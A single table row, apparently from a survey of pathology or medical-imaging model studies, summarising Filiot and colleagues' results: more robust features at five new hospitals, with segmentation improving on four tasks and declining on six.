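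| Filiot and colleagues (pathology) | None used | – | – | More robust features at five new hospitals | Segmentation up for 4, down for 6 | None | None |
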